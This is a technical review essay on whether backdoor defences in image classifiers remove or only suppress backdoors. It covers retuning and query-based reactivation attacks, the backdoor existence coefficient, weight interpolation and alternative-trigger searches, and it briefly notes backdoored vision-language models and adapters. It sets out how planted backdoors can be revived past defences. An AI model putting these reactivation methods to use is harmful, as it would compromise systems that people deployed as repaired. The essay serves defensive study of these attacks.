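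Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. These figures match the attack success rate after retuning, averaged over the main settings in their tables (four for ANP, which they ran only on CIFAR-10, and six for FST). The increase in attack success rate over the defended models is one or two percentage points smaller.

Some backdoors came back only partly, which the averages don't show. The detailed tables cover 111 combinations of defence, attack and setting, not counting exact purification or the researchers' own defence, Path-Aware Minimization. Retuning took the ASR above 50% in 96 of them. Most of the other 15 still ended far above the control, but results varied between networks. After I-BAU, retuning with five BadNets images brought the ASR back to 100% on ResNet-18 but only 17.9% on ResNet-50. After FT-SAM, the label-consistent backdoor returned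 to 97.9% on ResNet-18, 18.0% on ResNet-50 and 12.2% on DenseNet-161. A claim that a particular defence leaves the backdoor in place therefore needs testing on more than one network.

Only one of the 111 models did no worse than the control. ANP had repaired a Blended backdoor planted with 1% of the data, and retuning brought it to 0.8%, against 2.8% for a never-poisoned model. On this test the defence removed the backdoor, although retuning on a single poisoned image is a weak test. The figures for Blended also vary more than the rest. The same never-poisoned model reached 8.1% in the other ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, presumably because the result depends heavily on which image carries the trigger.

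### Anyone can poison a model they can retrain

Anyone who can retrain a model can plant a backdoor in it, whether or not it had one before. A backdoor that appears after retraining therefore does not by itself prove that the original survived the defence. A real attacker with this much access would also have little need for an old backdoor.

The never-poisoned control model received the same training as the defended models and acquired almost no backdoor. The few poisoned images are therefore not enough to create the behaviour that the defended models showed, and something already in those models must have helped. The backdoor's return after so little training is the evidence that the defences only suppressed it.

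Min and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor, because it can if given enough poisoned images. They report in their appendix that ten BadNets images on CIFAR-10 would already raise a clean model's ASR significantly, which is partly why they kept the numbers low. That choice is sensible, because a dose that gives every model a backdoor would not distinguish defended models from clean ones. But the gap between 100% and 0.2% was measured at one particular dose. For BadNets, the range of doses that separates the two may be quite narrow, since a defended model needs at most five images and a never-poisoned one begins to respond somewhere between five and ten. So although the backdoor clearly survives, it might reduce the number of poisoned images an attacker needs by only a handful.

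Retraining on different numbers of poisoned samples would directly measure how much any remaining backdoor helps an attacker. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports such a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers retrained defended models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50, while the ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own defence, OrthoPurify. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. They compared it with two other defences and an undefended model, but not with a never-poisoned model, which is needed to show how many samples it takes to build the backdoor from scratch. The slower rise shows that OrthoPurify did better than pruning,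 but it could still fall well short of removing the backdoor.

The control is easy to add. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports results for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. One epoch of training on five poisoned examples restored a 100% ASR, while the base model without an adapter stayed at 0%. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) had raised the underlying question before Min and colleagues did. It lists the ease of re-injecting a backdoor among the after-effects of a defence, which it calls "backdoor sequela".

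### What the two controls leave open

As in the trigger search by Zhu, Liang and Wu, the never-poisoned model had not gone through any of the defences. Pruning or fine-tuning might itself make a network easier to retrain, so it would pick up any new trigger faster.

Such an effect probably doesn't explain much of the gap, though, because the five defences work in very different ways. For example, ANP switches off some neurons and leaves the rest unchanged, while FST pushes the final layer away from its old values. It would be a strange coincidence if all of them made a network so much easier to retrain that five images take it to 100%. Applying each defence to a never-poisoned model and then retuning it would settle the question, and would take very little work compared with the experiments that Min and colleagues ran.

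Exact purification fills some of this gap, since it also fine-tunes a backdoored model, and the result was as hard to retune as the never-poisoned model. But the comparison is not neutral, because exact purification trains the model on images with the trigger and their correct labels. This teaches the model to ignore that trigger, and retuning must first undo that training. The other defences give no such protection. The result does show that a repaired model can withstand this amount of retuning, without the need to train a new one. Min and colleagues attribute this resistance to how far exact purification moves the weights from those of the backdoored model. They examined this through linear mode connectivity, a method that tests models at points along the straight line between two sets of weights.

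### A second team's results

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the FT-SAM team) repeated the test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using one to five poisoned images per attack. They report that the clean images in the retuning set amounted to 0.02% of the training data, which would be ten images. They most likely meant a fraction of 0.02, or 1,000 images, since they say they followed the original implementation.

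Their averages include models on which the defence had not worked. BTI-DBF, for example, left the Blended trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.6%, so the table below counts only attacks whose ASR fell below 20% after the defence. RNP (Reconstructive Neuron Pruning) is another pruning method.

| Defence | Attacks under 20% ASR | Their average ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| SAU | 8 of 10 | 79.4% |
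| BTI-DBF | 6 of 10 | 57.4% |
| ANP | 8 of 10 | 42.9% |
| RNP | 7 of 10 | 37.7% |
| Exact purification | 10 of 10 | 10.0% |

The backdoors again returned in many defended models, but less uniformly than Min and colleagues had found. The most puzzling difference concerns ANP and BadNets. Both teams used ResNet-18 and five poisoned images, but the ASR after retraining was 100% in one paper and 3.6% in the other. The defender chooses how much ANP prunes. Min and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of low ASR and high accuracy, which may well prune no more than necessary. If so, whether ANP removes or suppresses this backdoor depends on the threshold, and the usual test cannot help defenders choose it because the model passes in both cases.

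Exact purification also did worse here. It held eight of the ten attacks to 2.6% or less, but SSBA returned to 26.1% and Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger, to 70.8%. As the team describes it, their version pastes a single fixed pattern into the images. That would not reproduce a trigger that differs from image to image, as SSBA's does, so the defender would not have trained the model on the true trigger.

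Refool might also be unusually easy to plant. If two images are enough to teach it to any model, the 70.8% is not evidence about the repair. Zhu and colleagues state that clean models resist retuning, but their table has no row for a never-poisoned model, so readers cannot check this for Refool. The number of images at which retuning plants a new backdoor, rather than reactivating a surviving one, differs between attacks, so researchers have to find it for each.

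### From a change in weights to a change in the image

Retuning requires write access to the model, which an attacker rarely has once someone else has deployed it. Min and colleagues therefore looked for a change to the image that would have the same effect as retuning the weights. They call the result the query-based reactivation attack.

In the worked example, the defended model classifies a picture of a dog with the white square as "dog", while a retuned copy classifies it as "aeroplane". The attacker trains a small network, the generator, which receives an image and returns a faint pattern to add to it. She trains it to make the defended model's output on the altered image match the retuned copy's output on the original. The pattern must therefore make the defended model classify a dog with the square as "aeroplane", but it should not change the classification of a dog without the square,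 which both models already classify as "dog".

Min and colleagues first tried this objective alone. It produced patterns that also fooled a never-poisoned model, much as adversarial examples would, so they added a penalty. The full objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{S}\big(l(W_{ra};x),\ l(W_p;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi(\theta;x))\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(W_e;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi(\theta;x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

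Here φ is the generator with weights θ, and ε limits the change in any colour value to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The other weights are W_p for the defended model, W_ra for the retuned copy and W_e for an exactly purified model. The function l returns a model's output scores before they become probabilities, and 𝓢 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of outputs differ. The second term is the penalty, which grows when the altered image makes the exactly purified model err. Its weight, α, is 0.1 for the label-consistent attack and 0.2 for the others. The exactly purified model replaces a never-poisoned one, which an attacker might not have.

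The generator was trained on 500 clean and 500 triggered images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its patterns raised the attack success rate against the five defences by 66.13 percentage points on average. The patterns rarely pushed images without the trigger into the target class, and they had little effect on models that had never been poisoned.

### Who could carry it out

An attacker with a finished generator only needs to send images and read the answers, as the name suggests. Building the generator requires far more. She needs a copy of the defended model that she can retune, the original trigger, and an exactly purified model, which she can make only from the backdoored one. During training she also has to compute how each change to the generated pattern affects the defended model's output, which in practice requires access to its weights.

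Later descriptions omit this distinction. Zhu and colleagues present the attacker as having no access to the model's parameters, although the attack begins by retuning them. The attack Min and colleagues built fits a different case, such as a company that repairs a downloaded model and publishes the repaired version. An attacker could work on her own copy and then send the altered images to the company's service.

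If the defended model is private, the attacker has to build the generator for a version she has repaired herself and rely on transfer. When Min and colleagues tried patterns made for one defence on models repaired with the others, the ASR averaged 32.1%. This figure is more relevant to an attacker limited to queries, and it is less than half of what one might expect from the 66-point gain. Zhu, Liang and Wu reached much higher rates in their transfer attack, mostly above 70%, but they optimised one pattern on several defended models at once, used a different size limit and applied no penalty.

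### Is it more than an adversarial perturbation?

Min and colleagues argue that the patterns are not typical adversarial perturbations because they fail on models that were never poisoned. They also say the patterns accurately reflect the weight changes that reactivate the backdoor.

Much of that failure comes from the penalty, which rewards the generator for patterns that leave the exactly purified model's answers correct. That model has much in common with a never-poisoned one, and without the penalty the patterns did fool a never-poisoned model. The limit of 16 brightness levels, twice what is common for CIFAR-10, is also easily large enough for ordinary adversarial examples. A real attacker would have no reason to include the penalty, because it only restricts the patterns available. The penalty is there to support the scientific claim, but it means that the evaluation measures something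 close to what the training required.

The result still shows that the defended models differ from the exactly purified one in some way that an attacker can exploit. The penalty applied to one model and the evaluation used another, so the generator had to find patterns whose failure carried over from the first to the second. Under this restriction, it found patterns that worked on the defended models, which would have been impossible if those models had responded to every input just as the exactly purified one did. It is unclear whether this difference is the old backdoor. Two classifiers without backdoors also differ in many small ways, and an optimiser might well find patterns that fool one but not the other.

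The low success on images without the trigger is even weaker evidence. Half of the training images were clean, and the objective rewarded the generator for leaving the model's predictions on them unchanged. The generator receives the whole image, so it could learn to add an adversarial pattern only when the white square is present. The generator would then be responding to the trigger, and the defended model might not react to it at all. One could check this by computing the pattern for an image of a dog with the square and adding it to the same image without the square. If the model still classified the dog as an aeroplane, the pattern alone would be enough to cause the error.

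A control for the main claim would need three models. The attack would target a never-poisoned model repaired with the same defence, a second never-poisoned model would be used for the penalty, and a backdoored model would supply the outputs for the generator to imitate. If the ASR rose by much less than 66 points in this control, the old backdoor would probably explain the difference. Neither team reports such an experiment. Zhu and colleagues found that the query-based attack reached only 1.5% on exactly purified models, but if they kept the original penalty, this low figure also followed from the attack's design, because the objective penalised success on the kind of model under attack.

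The retuning results are therefore much better evidence that backdoors survive. Retuning does not penalise attack success on the never-poisoned control model, so that model could have acquired the backdoor if the few poisoned images had been enough to create it.

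## What remains inside a defended network

Retuning shows that something in most defended models makes the backdoor easy to restore, but it doesn't show what that is or where it is, so both teams also looked inside the models. Zhu, Liang and Wu compared neuron activity before and after a defence, while Min and colleagues tested models whose weights lie between those of the backdoored and defended models.

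### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. It compares the backdoored model, the defended model and a never-poisoned model, all with the same architecture.

The calculation starts by finding the neurons that respond to the trigger, using a measure that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2022, the trigger-activated change (TAC). For neuron k in layer l, it is the average difference between the neuron's activation on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it:

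$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|m_k^{(l)}(x)-m_k^{(l)}(x_\xi)\big\|_2$$

Here m is the activation, x is an image, and x_ξ is the same image with the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu compute this quantity in the backdoored model, select the neurons in each layer that the trigger changes most, and take the neurons at the same positions in the other two models.

They then measure how similarly these neurons respond to triggered images in two models. For this they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of activations from one model, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and Y the same table from another model. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version, as *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) gives it, is:

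$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The double bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images differ from one another in the same way in both models, and 0 if the two patterns of differences are unrelated. If each table has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns.

The last step rescales the similarities so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the never-poisoned model 0, and averages over the N layers:

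$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

S is the CKA between two models in layer l. The subscript A stands for the backdoored model, D for the defended one and C for the never-poisoned one. S_{A,A} is always 1 because it compares the backdoored model with itself.

### A two-layer example

Take a network with two layers of three neurons each. In the backdoored model, the trigger changes the neurons in layer 1 by 0.2, 0.5 and 5 on average, and those in layer 2 by 0.3, 6 and 0.4. Keeping only the most affected neuron in each layer leaves the third neuron in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. Their activations on four triggered images might be:

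| Layer | Model | Activations | Minus their mean | CKA with the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoored | 4, 6, 8, 6 | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Defended | 1, 4, 5, 2 | −2, 1, 2, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Never-poisoned | 0, 2, 2, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Backdoored | 5, 9, 9, 5 | −2, 2, 2, −2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defended | 1, 4, 3, 0 | −1, 2, 1, −2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Never-poisoned | 0, 6, 2, 4 | −3, 3, −1, 1 | 0.2 |

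In layer 1, multiplying the defended model's centred values by the backdoored model's, pair by pair, and adding the products gives 8. The sums of squares are 8 and 10, so the CKA is 8²/(8 × 10), or 0.8. The rescaled similarity is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 in layer 1 and (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.875 in layer 2. Their average, the BEC, is about 0.74.

### FST scores high, adversarial training lower

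Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the BEC stayed well above zero in defended models even where the ASR had dropped almost to nothing. The BEC was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU. They suggest that SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU resemble adversarial training, whereas FST relies mainly on reinitialisation. They also plotted activations from the last four convolutional layers, and the same backdoor-related neurons stood out in the defended model as in the backdoored one.

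They also report a strong positive correlation between BEC and ASR in their white-box attack for most of the backdoors. If this correlation holds, BEC would measure something an attacker can use.

This correlation may not add much. Each coefficient presumably rests on six points, one per defence, and a correlation between so few points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Some of the points also provide little evidence about partial repairs. The four models that Neural Cleanse apparently left unchanged have a BEC of 1 by definition and an ASR near 100%. For Blended, all six white-box rates lie between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the correlation there describes differences of at most 1.5 percentage points. FT-SAM also fits the correlation poorly, because its BEC is relatively low but its average white-box ASR is within a percentage point of FST's.

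The retuning results of Min and colleagues fit even less well. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the same rate as in the BEC experiments, retuning brought the average ASR to 99.2% after i-BAU, 91.9% after FST and 78.2% after FT-SAM. If the BEC measured how much of a backdoor is left to revive, i-BAU should have had a lower ASR than FST after retuning. The two teams used somewhat different networks and had only three attacks in common, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but a low BEC still can't be taken as evidence of removal.

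### What the coefficient leaves out

CKA does not measure how strongly neurons respond. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected data, counts this among CKA's advantages. Scaling every activation in a layer by the same factor leaves CKA at 1, so differences in scale that come from the details of training do not affect it. But a defence that cut the backdoor neurons' response to a hundredth of its former size might well have disabled them, and CKA would still be 1.

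Subtracting the mean causes a similar problem, because Zhu, Liang and Wu compare only triggered images. Suppose the trigger raises the first neuron's activation in the example by 4 on every image, and a defence removes exactly that increase. The activations go from 4, 6, 8, 6 to 0, 2, 4, 2. After centring, both rows are −2, 0, 2, 0, and their CKA is 1. Centring removes the part of the trigger's effect that is the same for all images. That part may be most of the backdoor in an attack like BadNets, where every image carries the same patch. In the table above, the layer-2 neuron is on average less active in the defended model than in the never-poisoned one (2 against 3), and the model still scores 0.74. The activation plots avoid this problem, but they are illustrations rather than measurements. Including the clean version of each image would keep the trigger's common effect in the comparison.

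Comparing neurons at the same positions in all three models creates a further problem. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) notes that reordering a layer's neurons does not affect CKA, but this applies only when the comparison covers the whole layer, not just selected neurons such as 17, 40 and 52. The defended model started from the backdoored model's weights, so its neuron 17 is a slightly altered version of the original. In a network trained separately from a different random start, neuron 17 could respond to something else entirely. The defended model would therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the never-poisoned model does, even if the defence had removed the backdoor completely.

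This may also explain the ranking. Defences that change the early and middle layers a lot would score low, and those that concentrate on the final layer would score high, whatever happened to the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu did not include an exactly purified model, which resists retuning and would have been a useful control. If it also had a high BEC, the coefficient would mostly be measuring common ancestry.

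The rescaling can also be unstable. Kornblith and colleagues compared separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their CKA approached 1 as the networks became wider, in the early layers first. If the never-poisoned model already has a similarity of 0.95 in layer 1, the denominator is only 0.05. A defended model with a similarity of 0.96 then scores 0.2 in that layer, and one with 0.93 scores −0.4. With layer 2 unchanged, this difference of 0.03 lowers the toy network's BEC from 0.54 to 0.24. The formula allows negative values, although Zhu, Liang and Wu give the coefficient's range as 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues, who repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, noticed negative values and passed the coefficient through a sigmoid. This function maps any number to between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make the underlying ratio more reliable.

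### Published criticism of CKA

Other researchers have criticised CKA for reasons unrelated to backdoors. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers shifted a single data point in one of two identical sets of activations. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. The researchers also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on its behaviour.

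Deliberate manipulation isn't a concern for Zhu, Liang and Wu's results, because nobody had tuned their models to produce a particular score. It would become one if developers started to advertise defences by their BEC. Sensitivity to single images already matters, and it can raise or lower the score. One triggered image with extreme activations can dominate the calculation. If a defended model inherits that outlier from the backdoored model, the two will look alike almost regardless of the other images.

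*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that similarity scores between 0 and 1 have no intuitive meaning. The BEC has the same problem. Rescaling fixes the two ends of the scale, but a score of 0.74 does not mean that 74% of the backdoor is left, and a model with 0.6 isn't necessarily safer than one with 0.7. *Deconstructing deep active inference* mentions that CKA tends to underestimate similarity between different kinds of layers, but this is not a problem here because all three models have the same architecture.

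CKA provides some information about function. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared several similarity measures by how well they tracked the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, and CKA did better than one of the older measures. But *No Free Efficiency* (2026) states that a high CKA shows only that two layers preserve a similar geometry: the same inputs lie close together or far apart in both. Two layers can have the same geometry while the rest of the network uses them differently.

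The main gap in the inference from BEC to backdoor is that a neuron may still respond to the white square even if no later layer turns that response into "aeroplane". Finding out whether the neurons matter requires intervening on them. A researcher could switch off the selected neurons in a defended model and repeat the reactivation attack. If the adjusted trigger worked just as well, it did not depend on those neurons. A second test is model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the early layers of a model repaired with FST still produced "aeroplane" on triggered images when attached to the final layer of the backdoored model, the trigger's signal would have survived through those early layers.

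The BEC is a tool for researchers, because measuring it requires the trigger and a never-poisoned model for comparison, and a defender has neither. Zhu, Liang and Wu acknowledge that nobody can optimise a defence for it directly, but they expect their attack would struggle against a defence that lowered both BEC and ASR.

### Mixing the weights of two models

Min and colleagues avoided activations altogether. They took the backdoored model and the defended model, mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured how often the original trigger worked on the resulting models. If W₀ stands for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the defended ones, the mixed model is:

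$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Interpolation moves each weight in a straight line from its value in the backdoored model, at t = 0, to its value in the defended model, at t = 1. A weight that is 2.0 in the first and 1.0 in the second is 1.75 at t = 0.25. Interpolation involves no training. For ANP, moving from t = 1 towards t = 0 gradually scales the pruned neurons back up.

The method comes from research on linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Researchers often picture the error as a landscape over all possible weights, where low-error regions are basins and a rise in error between two good models is a barrier. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in the same basin.

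Min and colleagues plotted the backdoor error (1 − ASR) for the five defences and for exact purification. The ordinary defended models tended to regain an ASR of more than 20% once over half of the weight came from the backdoored model. The exactly purified model was still at 2% or less at that point, and its ASR stayed low until over 80% of the weight came from the backdoored model. The 20% is an average over several attacks, so individual attacks could differ widely. With four attacks, for example, one backdoor at 80% and three at zero would also average 20%.

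The team's conclusion that backdoored and defended models lie in two separate basins holds only for the backdoor error. On clean images they found almost no barrier between the two, so by the usual definition the models are linearly connected. The backdoor error rises from one model to the other because the trigger works in the backdoored model and fails in the defended one, as the defence intended. This rise is not a ridge between two low points. Because there is almost no barrier on clean images, someone who holds both sets of weights can blend the backdoor back in with little effect on clean accuracy.

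### From the line to relearning

Min and colleagues use these curves to explain their retuning results. Retuning takes only a few small steps, which may be enough to restore the backdoor if models with a working backdoor lie close by. The line between the two models is one direction in which such models certainly exist, and for most defences they begin roughly halfway. Starting from the exactly purified model, retuning along that line would have to cover more than 80% of the distance, and five epochs on a handful of images may not be enough for that.

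The explanation is plausible, but retuning need not follow the line. A network has millions of weights, and a shorter route to the backdoor may lead in another direction. Also, t measures a proportion of the line, not a distance. Suppose two defended models lie 4 and 20 units from the backdoored model, and both regain the backdoor halfway along the line. The first needs to move 2 units and the second 10, but their curves look identical.

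The paper contains a possible counterexample. It reports notable differences between BTI-DBF and exact purification along these paths in one passage, but describes their curves as similar in another. If the curves are similar, they did not predict that BTI-DBF models would relearn the backdoor readily and exactly purified models would not. More direct support comes from an intervention. The team's own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes a model further from the backdoored weights along this path, and models repaired this way resisted retuning better, although the defence also changes other things about the training.

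### A strong counterweight can look like removal

The curves do not show whether the backdoor's mechanism is gone. A small calculation illustrates why. Suppose a triggered picture of a dog gets a push of 10 towards "aeroplane" from the backdoor, while the rest of the image favours "dog" by 2. The model answers "aeroplane" whenever the push is greater than 2. Three defences could all make the trigger fail:

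| What the defence does | Push at point t | Backdoor returns when the backdoored model's share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the backdoor connection to zero | 10 − 10t | 20% |
| Leaves it intact and adds a counterweight of 16 | 10 − 16t | 50% |
| Leaves it intact and adds a counterweight of 40 | 10 − 40t | 80% |

The bottom two rows happen to match the thresholds that Min and colleagues observed, and in both the original connection is untouched. The only defence that removes that connection is the one whose backdoor returns earliest along the line.

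This model has a single connection, and a deep network can behave quite differently. If the backdoor's signal passes through ten layers and the defence reduces the relevant weight in each to zero, the push at point t is 10 × (1 − t)¹⁰, and the backdoor returns only when the backdoored model's share exceeds about 85%. A late return can therefore result from either complete removal or a strong counterweight.

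Exact purification may leave the old connection in place and add a counterweight to it, because its training rewards anything that cancels the trigger's effect. The model may then resist retuning because the counterweight is large, but it might be less robust to changes that damage the counterweight itself. This could be tested by switching off small groups of neurons in an exactly purified model, without any training on poisoned images. If the original trigger started to work again, that would show the old connection had survived purification.

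## Different triggers that reach the same backdoor

If the old connection survives exact purification, a different pattern might still set off the backdoor. In March 2026, a group of researchers argued that this is normal, because training on one trigger creates a weakness in the network that many patterns can activate, and defences that disable the original trigger mostly leave that weakness in place. They call the other patterns alternative triggers and built a search, the feature-guided attack, to find them in defended models.

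The idea that different triggers can reach the same backdoor is older than the reactivation attacks. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, 2019) described the original trigger as one point in the space of all pixel patterns, and the model as generalising from that point to a distribution of working triggers.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found alternative triggers for a backdoor without knowing the original. They placed a denoising network in front of a backdoored classifier and combined its predictions over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the classifier harder to fool, and the large changes needed to fool it contain visible blotches of colour. A person makes a small patch from one of these blotches and pastes it onto other images. On a five-class ImageNet model,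 one such patch worked on 89.2% of images, while the original trigger worked on 72.6%.

They also ran the procedure on never-poisoned classifiers. In a small user study, patches that participants made this way succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% of the time on clean ones. This is good evidence that backdoored models respond to triggers they weren't trained on, at least when the original trigger is a patch. But nobody had repaired these models, so the result doesn't show how many alternative triggers still work after a defence.

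### The backdoor direction

ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its final layer computes a score for each class from them. The backdoor direction is the average change in these features when the trigger is added:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\varphi(T(x_i))-\varphi(x_i)\big]$$

Here φ(x) is the features of image x, and T adds the trigger. If the white square raises the average value of the first feature from 0.2 to 3.2 and lowers that of the second from 1.0 to 0.6, then the first two entries of d are 3 and −0.4.

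To check that d captures the backdoor, the researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Without changing the images, they moved the images' features along d by an increasing fraction α of the trigger's full shift. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at α = 0 to about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1.

This is less informative than it looks, because the final layer is linear. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so moving along d changes the gap between two scores at a constant rate. Suppose "dog" leads "aeroplane" by 2.6 and the full shift moves the balance by 8 towards "aeroplane". With only these two classes, the probability of "aeroplane" is:

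$$p(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.6-8\alpha}}$$

That gives 7% at 0, 90% at 0.6 and 99.5% at 1, which matches the reported curve. The check shows that the average shift approximates the shifts of individual images well. It doesn't show that the backdoor has its own direction, because any direction that favours "aeroplane" by the same amount would produce the same curve, including the one from the average dog to the average real aeroplane.

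Better evidence for that comes from vision transformers, a type of classifier that splits an image into patches and processes them together. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, computed the same average difference at intermediate layers and then deleted it from the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

The altered layers' outputs can no longer have any component along r̂, the direction scaled to length 1. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. It ended below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100.

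If the deleted direction were just the one for real aeroplanes, clean accuracy would fall sharply. A CIFAR-10 model that could no longer recognise its target class would lose nearly ten points, but the 12 CIFAR-10 models lost 1.5 on average. The backdoor in these networks therefore seems to have a direction largely separate from the one for the class itself. This check doesn't help on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where losing one class lowers accuracy by a point or less. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the effect with the original trigger, so their result doesn't show whether the deletion removed the backdoor or suppressed it. They don't offer the deletion as a defence, because it requires knowing the trigger.

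### A search guided by the direction

The feature-guided attack starts from a clean image without the white square and looks for a change δ that does two things at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)-\beta\,A\big(\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x),\,d\big)$$

The left-hand term is an ordinary targeted attack, which makes the model output "aeroplane". In the other term, A measures how well the change in features lines up with the backdoor direction, and β sets how much this alignment counts. The attacker needs the model's weights to run the search, which takes 200 gradient steps, and the original trigger to compute d. In the main experiments, β is 1 and ε allows each colour value to change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

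The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that alternative triggers are inevitable. The network compresses the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, which means that many different changes to an image produce the same shift in features. After backdoor training, the final layer's weights for "aeroplane" have a large component along d. Any change that shifts the features in that direction therefore raises the score for "aeroplane", whether or not it looks like the trigger.

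However, much of this is also true of a network that was never poisoned. It also has weights for "aeroplane", and many different changes to an image push the features towards them, which is one way to describe ordinary adversarial examples. The argument shows that other patterns exist, but not that backdoor training made them easier to find.

The researchers ran the ordinary targeted attack for comparison, without the guidance term. On ResNet-18 with a limit of 32 levels, the success rates were as follows (in %, ordinary attack / guided attack):

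| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.7 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 93.6 / 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.4 / 96.3 | 95.5 / 94.2 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 82.1 / 80.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.2 / 89.5 | 98.1 / 97.5 | 96.4 / 96.3 | 68.8 / 63.4 |

The ordinary attack did at least as well as the guided one in all 12 cases. At this limit, its lead was biggest on Tiny ImageNet, which has the largest images, although the researchers suggest that guidance becomes more valuable as images get larger.

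The extra term is mainly meant to steer the attack through the backdoor, rather than to raise its success rate, because an ordinary attack may reach "aeroplane" by any route. The researchers claim that the term ensures this, which is too strong. The objective only rewards alignment with d, and if d overlaps with the direction towards real aeroplanes, even a well-aligned change may have little to do with the backdoor. Their appendix reports that guided changes align better with d than ordinary ones, but a few lines later it describes the alignment of the two as similar. They interpret the similarity as a sign that the region the backdoor uses is large, but overlap between d and the direction towards real aeroplanes would explain it just as well.

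### No search on a never-poisoned model

The researchers trained some models without poisoning them, but tested these only with the original triggers, which produced the target class at about the rate of chance. This confirms that a white square has no special effect on a clean model. The main experiments and appendices don't include either attack on a clean model, so they don't show how often a 200-step search would succeed on one.

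The same attack would probably succeed very often on a clean CIFAR-10 model. It perturbs each image separately, which is much easier than finding one pattern that works for all images, and Zhu, Liang and Wu found such a pattern even for a clean model. The per-image generator of Min and colleagues also fooled a clean model at first, with half the perturbation limit used here. The near-perfect success rates in the table therefore provide almost no evidence about backdoors. The researchers write that a universal alternative trigger would be the strongest evidence, but they leave it for future work.

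Another of their experiments hints at how much the backdoor helps. They ran an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label and tends to end up in whichever class is nearest. The target class, "aeroplane", was among the least frequent results, at 1.03% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. If the backdoor had moved that class closer to ordinary images, the attack should have produced it unusually often. The researchers conclude that the backdoor region exists but is far from most images.

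Earlier work found the opposite. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) report that untargeted adversarial examples for a backdoored model have features much like those of triggered images. The 2024 paper adds that these examples tend to move towards the target class. The two papers describe the comparison in nearly the same words, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The disagreement may come from differences between the networks. The 2026 models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the ResNet-18 versions reached only about 79% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% for the models of Min and colleagues.

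As a simple control, the researchers could run the targeted attack on the same backdoored network towards each of the other nine classes. If "aeroplane" were no easier to reach than "ship" or "frog", the backdoor would not be helping the search.

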